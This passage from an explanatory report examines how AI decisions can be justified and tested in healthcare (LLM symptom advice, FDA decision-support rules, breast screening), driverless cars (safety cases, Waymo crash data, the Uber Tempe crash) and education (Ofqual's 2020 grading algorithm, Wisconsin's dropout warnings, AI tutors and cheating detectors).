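| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
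| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than people without a model at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out details the model needed. When a model mentioned the right condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these suggestions were right. In participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent of the conditions were right, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the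 symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness they did not have. Newer models may be much better at asking for missing details. But neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so a developer who claims to have fixed the problem needs to repeat the study with people. Someone choosing between two suggested conditions might have benefited from reasons for and against each, particularly if those reasons mentioned symptoms the person could check, but an account of how the model computed its answer would hardly have helped.

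### Justifying a treatment to a patient

Even when patients know what is wrong, they may not know which treatment is right for them. Defenders of justifiable AI give the example of Dave, an imaginary cancer patient who would rather enjoy food with his community than gain a few years from chemotherapy. Palliative care, which aims to keep him comfortable, fits his values better. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy because most patients think a longer life is worth the side effects. The software she consults recommends palliative care.

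Suppose Susan knows that the software is right more often than she is. Its record gives her a good reason to take the disagreement seriously, but she can tell Dave only that the computer is usually right. If "right" means gaining the most years in good health, its record doesn't show that the advice suits him.

A list of influential inputs could make things worse. The software used Dave's ethnic group as a stand-in for his attitude to food. If he and Susan saw ethnicity near the top of a faithful list, they might conclude that the software was discriminating against him and choose chemotherapy, the wrong treatment for him.

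On this view, a treatment is justifiable to a patient only if it fits his values and he can see that it does. A justification for Dave would mention that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, and that he cares about this more than about living longer. He can rely on Susan for the medical part, but he is the best judge of what he values and can correct any mistake about it.

He needs that chance, because anything software inferred about his values from his background alone would be a guess. A language model could write an equally moving case for chemotherapy, about the extra years he would have with his family. So the software should probably phrase its point as a question for Susan to ask him. That would be a modest use of AI, and a good doctor might have asked anyway, but busy doctors overlook things in their own notes.

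The software in Dave's case is hypothetical. To test a real version, researchers could ask patients to write down what matters most to them before they hear about their options. Some patients would then get the usual information about risks and benefits, and others would also get a justification. The researchers could compare how often each group's choices fitted what they had written. They should also give some patients an argument for the option that fits their values less well, to find out whether the software helps people recognise what suits them or just persuades them.

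### The American rule on reviewable advice

US law gives software makers an incentive to supply reasons, but the reasons are for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains when such software is not a medical device and so escapes the agency's device rules. Under a law from 2016, it has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
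- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, and doesn't replace or direct that judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Breast-screening AI fails the first condition. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third, so it counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every device. Strictly, software that gives a clinician a single recommendation also fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

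Time pressure can also make software a device. The FDA thinks that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from the device rules, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. The discharge model for pneumonia patients is harder to classify because it advises a doctor with eleven patients waiting, but whether to send someone home isn't always an emergency. The FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

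The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind that method and the results of clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one of the agency's examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It shows the doctor the studies behind the ranking, how strong each study is, which studies best match the patient, and the warnings on each drug's label.

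The fourth condition calls for some explanation and some justification, as this reference uses those terms. A description of how the software applied its logic to this patient is an explanation. The studies and guidelines are part of a justification, because they support the recommendation regardless of how the software reached it. The FDA asks for this information however complex the software is, so a black box could in principle qualify. But in its guidance the FDA doesn't ask developers to test whether their explanations are faithful. The justification also covers only the medical evidence, so software could show Susan every relevant study of chemotherapy without prompting her to ask what Dave wants.

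The fourth condition also applies only to developers who want their software to avoid regulation as a device. Developers who can't meet it may still sell their product under the rules for devices. Those who meet all four conditions don't have to show the FDA that clinicians review the recommendations or catch the bad ones. In its guidance, the FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. That is a weak safeguard, given how often bad advice misled the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

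The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Under that approach, a chatbot that advises patients at home could need stronger evidence than one that drafts suggestions for a doctor.

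### Applying the yardstick to breast screening

Of the uses described here, AI-supported breast screening comes closest to maturity:

| Part of the yardstick | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target | Yes | Interval cancers rise by no more than 20% |
| A test the system can fail | Yes | The upper end of the interval had to stay below 1.20, and it was 1.18 |
| Evidence from real use | Yes in Sweden, not yet elsewhere | More than 105,000 women in a screening programme |
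| Someone answerable who must act on failure | Not shown | A trial can't settle who will be responsible afterwards |

The 20 per cent limit needs its own justification. At the rate in the group without AI, a 20 per cent rise would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The trial's best estimate is that AI lowers the number, but a programme that adopts the same limit accepts the risk of that rise to save radiologists' time. Women invited for screening should be able to find out who accepted that risk and why.

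A programme in another country would have to test the AI on its own scanners and patients, as Epic's customers learned, and test it again after any major update. It would also have to name someone with the power to bring back double reading. That person couldn't rely on interval cancers alone. A programme that screens 50,000 women would expect about 88. Chance could easily move that number by 18 in either direction, about as much as the 20 per cent rise the programme needs to detect. Counting the cancers would also take up to two years.

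A faster check would be to have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the scans that the AI had assigned to only one. The programme should decide in advance how many missed cancers in that sample would trigger a return to double reading. It also needs enough radiologists to resume double reading, which it may not have if it cut staff because the AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

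## Transport: safety evidence and accounts after a crash

Nobody can review a driverless car's decision to brake before it takes effect, whereas a second radiologist can reread a screening scan. At 30 miles an hour the car covers about 13 metres every second. It also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, most of whom never agreed to share the road with it.

Buijsman's case against relying on accuracy alone depends largely on people ignoring good advice or following bad advice. A driverless car has no human driver to advise, so that objection mostly disappears and the reliability-first view is at its strongest. But its supporters must still explain how to prove that a car is reliable. Buijsman mentions Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Developers generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing.

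### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its safety case must show an "absence of unreasonable risk".

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry patients from the car park to the entrance at up to 15 miles an hour. The main claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on the hospital's road. Three smaller claims support it:

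| Claim | Evidence | How a critic might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects people in its path from 30 metres away | 10,000 staged and simulated crossings, by day and night | Nobody in the tests used a wheelchair or pushed a bicycle |
| It can stop within 8 metres | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | All the tests used new tyres |
| It stops if a sensor fails | Engineers disconnected each sensor in turn | Two sensors could fail together |

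If all three claims hold, the shuttle will stop for anyone standing in the road more than 8 metres ahead, but it may still hit someone who steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. The safety case has to include this remaining risk and the reasons it is acceptable, perhaps that the hospital has banned parking along the route.

This argument justifies using the shuttle by showing that its behaviour stays within certain limits. The same argument could be made even if the shuttle ran on a black box, because it does not explain particular actions, such as why the shuttle slowed down outside the pharmacy on Tuesday.

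The strength of the argument depends on its evidence, which is harder to gather for machine learning than for ordinary software. Engineers can check ordinary software against its requirements at every stage of development, but McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing standards gave no basis for assuring systems that learn from examples. They think developers should also have to explain their choice of training data, for instance by showing that it covers every kind of road junction in the country where the car will drive. Someone outside the company should be able to reject the safety case, because a developer that writes and approves its own has an interest in the conclusion.

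### How many miles are enough?

In principle, a company could skip the argument and just count deaths. In 2013, according to RAND, an American research organisation, 32,719 people died on US roads. That was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true death rate is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*, the company has to drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

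$$e^{-pn}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from RAND's study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during testing, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths to about 578 million. Meeting these requirements would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles.

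Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula, a company could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury, so it can get good evidence on injuries long before it can get good evidence on deaths.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure, but they had been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, according to *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and killed a man. The crash still belongs in the count, because the figures for human drivers also include crashes they could not have avoided. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths separately.

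The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, whereas Waymo pools the results of many software versions. A new version might be worse than those that produced the good record, so each release needs its own safety case.

### The record so far

Waymo publishes a comparison of its vehicles' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows of figures below are calculated from the differences it published.

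| Crashes up to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another, with an injury | 88 | 169 | −48% |

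The figures in the third column depend heavily on the estimation method. Police records miss many human crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These adjustments give a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used police reports from the wider urban area without either adjustment and arrived at 1.27. Waymo did better than human drivers on both calculations, by 90 and 76 per cent respectively.

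Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Including doubtful cases, 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

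These results apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 such crashes without a driver, but outsiders can't tell whether that was a lot for the distance its cars drove. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

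The car was also empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so it had no occupants who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from all companies with human drivers and found that 28 per cent of the driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes with airbag deployments fell as much as its crashes with injuries. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

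### What an investigation can establish

A bereaved family can't learn from crash rates what happened. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

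The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not provided for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. Video from inside the car showed the operator repeatedly looking down, and records showed a television programme streaming on her phone.

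Investigators could establish all this without knowing why the network mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. They needed detailed logs and people who could explain the design. A heat map of the car's camera images might have helped Uber's engineers improve the classifier, but it would not have revealed the one-second delay.

The records could not show whether the delay was acceptable. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers must balance missed pedestrians against false alarms, and that in a car it may be right to accept many false alarms for safety. Uber chose to reduce false alarms and relied on the operator to brake. Whether that was reasonable depended on how well Uber had assessed the risk and supervised its operators. The NTSB found fault with both, although it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and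 the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) develops a method for finding the causes of such failures and tests it on cars with black-box controllers in two driving simulators. A cause is necessary if the failure would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the failure by itself. The operator's distraction in Tempe was probably necessary, since the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. It was not sufficient, because better software would have braked anyway. An investigator who stops at the first necessary cause may blame the operator and leave the software as it is. Researchers can replay a simulated crash with one thing changed, but they can do this for a real crash only if the car recorded enough data.

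### The questions people need answered

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes two kinds of question that a robot should be able to answer. The example is a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. Its operator might ask why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and a safety inspector might ask why it can't go to a third, which is too close to a drum.

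The software answers the operator by looking up its stored sensor readings, what it concluded from them, and which plan this triggered. It answers the inspector by trying out the forbidden instruction without moving and reporting which rule blocked it. For a car, the corresponding questions might be "Why did you carry on instead of braking?" after a crash, and "Why can't you pass this stopped school bus?" before approval.

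The design makes such answers possible by leaving the main decisions to a program that follows explicit rules and using neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as recognising objects. An answer would then accurately report the rule the program applied. But if the network had failed to recognise a pedestrian, the car could report only that it had detected no reason to stop. Luckcuck and colleagues present a worked example but have not yet built the system.

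A car could also learn to produce explanations by imitating examples. But *NARRATE* (2026) points out that most driving datasets with written explanations contain plausible reasons written by an observer, not the driver's own reasons. A passenger might find such an explanation reassuring, but an investigator needs to know what caused the manoeuvre. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) stresses that lawyers also need to trace faults when they argue about liability.

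The public account of a crash usually comes from the company. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (The Machine Record, 2026) reproduces one such report to the federal regulator. According to the report, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. The report describes everyone's movements and confirms that the automation was on, but the street names are blacked out. It may be entirely accurate, but Jang found that such narratives can mislead. Data on where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had done the striking in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the companies' narratives identified only seven of them. Investigators therefore need the recorded data as well as the narrative.

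### Safe enough for whom?

Suppose driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year. Deaths among people in cars fall from 70 to 20, but pedestrian deaths rise from 30 to 40. Saving 40 lives a year is a very strong reason to allow the cars. But pedestrians could fairly object that more of them are dying while the benefit goes to people in cars, and ask why the cars can't drive more slowly.

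Waymo argues, citing work by RAND, that waiting for perfect cars would lead to more deaths. That is a good argument about the total number of deaths, but it doesn't address how the risk is distributed. Waymo's figures show no sign of a trade like the one in the example, since crashes that injured pedestrians fell even more than injury crashes overall.

An average for all pedestrians can still hide a danger to a smaller group. Waymo's cars have illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, when children may be crossing. The company recalled its software and said it had fully installed a fix by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), the inquiry covers 2,895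 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents it covered would not appear in crash data, and a regulator that looked only at crash rates would not detect the danger until a child was hurt.

Public debate has paid more attention to whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected nearly 40 million answers to such dilemmas, for example whether to spare a child or an older person. These answers have been of limited use to engineers, because a car's software can seldom predict who would die under each option, and if there is time to choose between victims, the car can usually brake. In 2017 a German government ethics commission also ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age.

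Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who worked on the experiment, reply that the dilemmas matter when added up over many journeys. A car that keeps further from lorries on its left will pass closer to cyclists on its right. No single journey presents a dilemma, but over millions of them the car's position in the lane may determine how many cyclists and how many passengers die. This seems right, and it makes the question one of ordinary choices about speed and distance rather than split-second decisions. A developer can state those choices in its safety case, and cyclists can object to them.

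### The standards for approval

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which driverless vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improve road safety overall. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. The government planned to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

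UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over. Those records can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why a car failed to brake. UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for driverless systems, which would require a safety case and an audit of how the company manages safety.

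The British standard of a careful and competent driver is more demanding than the published crash comparisons, whose human drivers include drunk and distracted people. Waymo compares its software in simulations with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the road, but it says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A developer seeking approval in Britain would therefore need evidence about behaviour as well as crash rates, such as whether its cars stop for a school bus even when no child is crossing, as a careful and competent driver does.

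## Education: grading, warning systems and tutors

In March 2020 the government cancelled exams in England, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to grade students instead. Nobody will ever know what grades the students would have got in the exams, so the algorithm's errors can't be counted as a driverless car's crashes can. The public rejected the algorithm within days, although the method was simple enough to follow and Ofqual had published it. The case is therefore a good test of whether transparency is enough.

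### How the algorithm set grades

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and ranked the students. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the algorithm then predicted the spread of grades for each subject at each school from the school's past results, adjusted for how that year's students had done in earlier exams. The algorithm assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order.

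Suppose a school enters 20 students for A-level history, and the algorithm predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third gets a B, even if her teachers graded her an A and she deserved it, because in a class this size the algorithm uses the teachers' ranking but not their grades.

Past results are a poor guide for small classes, so there the algorithm mixed in the teachers' grades:

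$$\text{share getting a grade}=w\times\text{teachers' share}+(1-w)\times\text{predicted share}$$

The weight *w* was 1 for the smallest classes and fell to 0 at about 15 students, counting both current and past entries. This was statistically sensible, but teachers' grades were generous on the whole and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Students in small classes, which are common in private schools, benefited more from this generosity. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges.

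| Change from the teachers' grade | Share of 718,276 A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Lowered by three grades or more | 0.2% |
| Lowered by two | 3.3% |
| Lowered by one | 35.6% |
| Unchanged | 58.7% |
| Raised | 2.2% |

The algorithm lowered about 281,000 grades in all. Even so, the results were slightly better than in 2019.

### Why publishing the method didn't save it

In Ofqual's consultation, 89 per cent of respondents had agreed with its aims for the adjustment. Students got their results on 13 August. On 17 August the authorities abandoned the calculated grades. Each student eventually received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

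The details came too late for this to be a perfect test of transparency. According to Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired Parliament's Education Committee, the committee asked Ofqual on 7 July to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual waited until results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar approaches and that all four had failed to win public confidence. None of the four regulators had published its full method in advance, so their failures don't show that earlier publication would have failed too. With earlier publication, critics might have spotted the problem of the third-ranked student while Ofqual could still address it.

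Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, argued in a statement to MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the outcomes much more acceptable (Ofqual, 2020). He seems to be right about the main objection. A grade should record what a student has shown she can do, but the history student's B depended partly on the work of former students at her school. Learning this in July would have let her object sooner, but it would not have given her a good reason to accept the B.

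Ofqual had a good reason to adjust grades in general, because otherwise students would gain or lose from having generous or strict teachers. On Loi and colleagues' view, applying the adjustment consistently would also justify each grade. But the history student could accept Ofqual's aim and still reasonably deny that it justified her grade, since nothing she did that summer could have changed that grade. Taylor concluded that the public won't trust a grading process unless students can affect their results in a fair test. Ofqual had planned autumn exams for disappointed students, but for many these came too late for that year's university places.

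According to Ofqual's summary of the report, the method's predictions in tests on 2019 data were within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but one grade can decide a university place. Ofqual also knew that the method could misgrade bright students at historically weak schools. It estimated that this affected about 0.2 per cent of grades and relied on appeals to correct them.

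None of this shows that the teachers' grades were fairer. According to Ofqual, the algorithm reduced private schools' advantage overall, compared with the teachers' unadjusted grades. The public's objections were a good reason to reject the algorithm, but using the teachers' grades instead also needed a justification.

### Predicting who will drop out

Unlike Ofqual's algorithm, which replaced a test, a warning system is meant to get pupils help, so it can predict accurately and still not help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a warning system that Wisconsin introduced in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time, then labelled their risk of not doing so as low, moderate or high.

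Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. To test whether a high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils were almost identical, but the state advised schools to prioritise those labelled high-risk. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, which includes zero.

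The system may therefore have helped, but a decade of data was not enough to show that it did. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cut-off, and provides little evidence about those at greatest risk. A randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

One possible reason is that a school can't tell from a risk score what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils received.

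A good reason to help a particular pupil depends on a different quantity:

$$\text{benefit}=P(\text{graduates}\mid\text{help})-P(\text{graduates}\mid\text{no help})$$

Suppose tutoring would raise Ana's chance of graduating from 40 to 42 per cent and Ben's from 75 to 90. A risk score would rank Ana first for tutoring, but it would help Ben far more. Ana may need something else, such as a safe place to live. A SHAP chart of her score wouldn't reveal this, because the model predicts who will graduate, not what would help them do so.

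Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 per cent of pupils it ranked most at risk, 68 per cent graduated, compared with 61 per cent for a model that also used facts about individual pupils. They argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount, and that it is easier to justify sending money to struggling schools than to explain a pupil's "probability of dropout". Their argument assumes that help works about equally well for everyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, which Ana and Ben show may be false. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that targeting schools would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

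Among pupils with the same 80 per cent chance of graduating, the individual scores also differed by race, at about 0.35 for white pupils and about 0.6 for others. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first.

### Doing better with a tutor and learning from it

AI tutors help students directly, so better homework may reflect the tutor's help rather than what students have learned. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 75 students on a university course in mathematical proof to get early access to a chatbot and a tool that commented on their draft proofs, while another 78 had to wait. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the next exam, taken without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, though this difference was not statistically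 significant (interval −5.60 to 0.66).

Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages tended to do worse in the next exam. This may be because struggling students asked for more help, although the researchers adjusted for earlier marks and confidence. Greater use of the feedback tool, which required students to attempt a proof first, was not linked to worse results.

The chatbot, which ran on a 2024 model, also made mistakes that students would struggle to notice. One student asked why his method for counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks was wrong. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands twice, but the method actually left out hands in which two of the other cards had the same rank.

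Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, had a more encouraging result with newer models. They studied 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, who practised for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. After an hour with an AI tutor, people's scores on a new test, taken without help, rose by 6.15 percentage points more than those of people who watched unrelated videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about equally well overall.

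The two results are compatible. The GRE tutors planned a lesson around each person's mistakes, whereas the proof students could ask a chatbot for the next step of their homework. The GRE study also compared the tutors with no teaching at all, and its final test came straight after the lesson. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that gains from studying with AI lasted at least a week, but schools need them to last until the exam and beyond. Schools should therefore judge a tutor by what pupils can do later without it.

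### When teachers check the AI

Schools might hope that teachers will catch an AI's mistakes if it gives reasons. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The AI's verdict was right in 80 per cent of cases. The table gives combined figures for both groups, calculated from their published averages.

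| What people saw | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.7% | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| AI's verdict | 17.0% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 13.5% | 77.4% | 73.7% |

Written reasons made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect verdicts. They didn't significantly improve accuracy, and they raised the time per case from about 6 seconds to about 11. The trained tutors rejected more incorrect verdicts than the others did, but they also rejected more correct ones and were less accurate overall. Judging a sentence of praise is much easier than marking an essay, but the pattern matches the medical experiments. A teacher's signature on an AI's mark is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it.

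### Marks and accusations

A pupil who gets a low mark from a machine should be able to contest it. The school could give her the marking criteria, point to the passages that met or missed them, and show how it marked similar work. She could then reply, for example, that she did discuss the causes of the war on page two. If software wrote those reasons after the marking, they may not be what produced the mark. On appeal, a teacher should mark the essay afresh without seeing the machine's mark or its reasons. The school would have to test the system on matched essays that differ only in dialect to find out whether it penalises dialect, because a pupil cannot tell from her own mark.

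An accusation of cheating needs stronger reasons, because it can end in punishment. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 pupils used AI, it flags 90 of them and 18 innocent pupils, so one in six accused pupils is innocent. If only 20 used AI, it flags 18 of them and about 20 innocent pupils, so more than half of the accused are innocent. A school that doesn't know how many pupils cheat can't tell how likely a flagged pupil is to have cheated.

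Even an accurate AI-detection score can't show whether the pupil had AI write her argument or only correct her spelling, or whether her teacher had allowed it. Highlighting the "suspicious" sentences doesn't help, because she can't use a sentence itself to prove that she wrote it. The school would need evidence she can respond to, such as earlier drafts, invented sources, or her failure to explain the essay in conversation, though that failure is weak evidence if she is nervous.

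Chen, Judicke and colleagues used a language model to sort students' chatbot sessions into requests for help, requests for answers and other messages. Such labels can be fragile, since redefining the third category moved 6 of the 106 students into or out of the group that had asked for answers. The researchers advise against basing grades or discipline on labels alone.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

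- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including to steer their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can get access to
- watching for forbidden behaviour during tests

Automated essay marking clearly falls under the second. A tutor that assesses pupils and adjusts their lessons probably does too, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not. The fourth covers tests, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a detector that checks homework. A dropout warning that only directs extra help doesn't fit neatly under any of the four. A formula like Ofqual's might fall outside the Act because people wrote out all its rules, so it may not count as AI.

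The Act also bans the use in schools of systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use a camera to score how bored its pupils look. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk uses have been postponed.

### Children who can't opt out

Pupils have less choice than adult patients, who can usually refuse a treatment or see another doctor. Most pupils are minors, the law requires them to attend school, and few families can change schools because they dislike the software. Agreement from a pupil or parent therefore does little to justify a system. The school needs reasons for using it that would hold up if they objected, and it must explain those reasons in a way that a 13-year-old can understand and a parent can act on.

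A label can also do harm by itself. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a Black student in Wisconsin wrote that the words "high risk" discourage pupils who are already struggling. Teachers who see the label may also expect less of those pupils.

The damage may take years to appear. Wisconsin's schools relied mainly on scores from eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, and learned four years later who had graduated. The 2020–21 model was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. By the time anyone finds a fault in the model, the pupils it harmed have left school, and correcting it comes too late to help them.

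### Applying the yardstick to the warning system

The stated target of Wisconsin's system was to raise graduation rates, especially among disadvantaged pupils, but a target needs a number and a date. For example, the state could have required that pupils labelled high-risk graduate at least three percentage points more often than similar pupils without the label.

The system passed a test of how well it ranked pupils by risk, but testing the choice of target requires measuring how much the help benefits pupils. A trial to measure this was feasible. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 70 to 75 per cent takes about 1,250 pupils in each group, and roughly 7,000 pupils in each year group received the high-risk label. Where there wasn't enough tutoring or counselling for everyone, a lottery for who got it first would have been fair and would also have shown whether the help worked.

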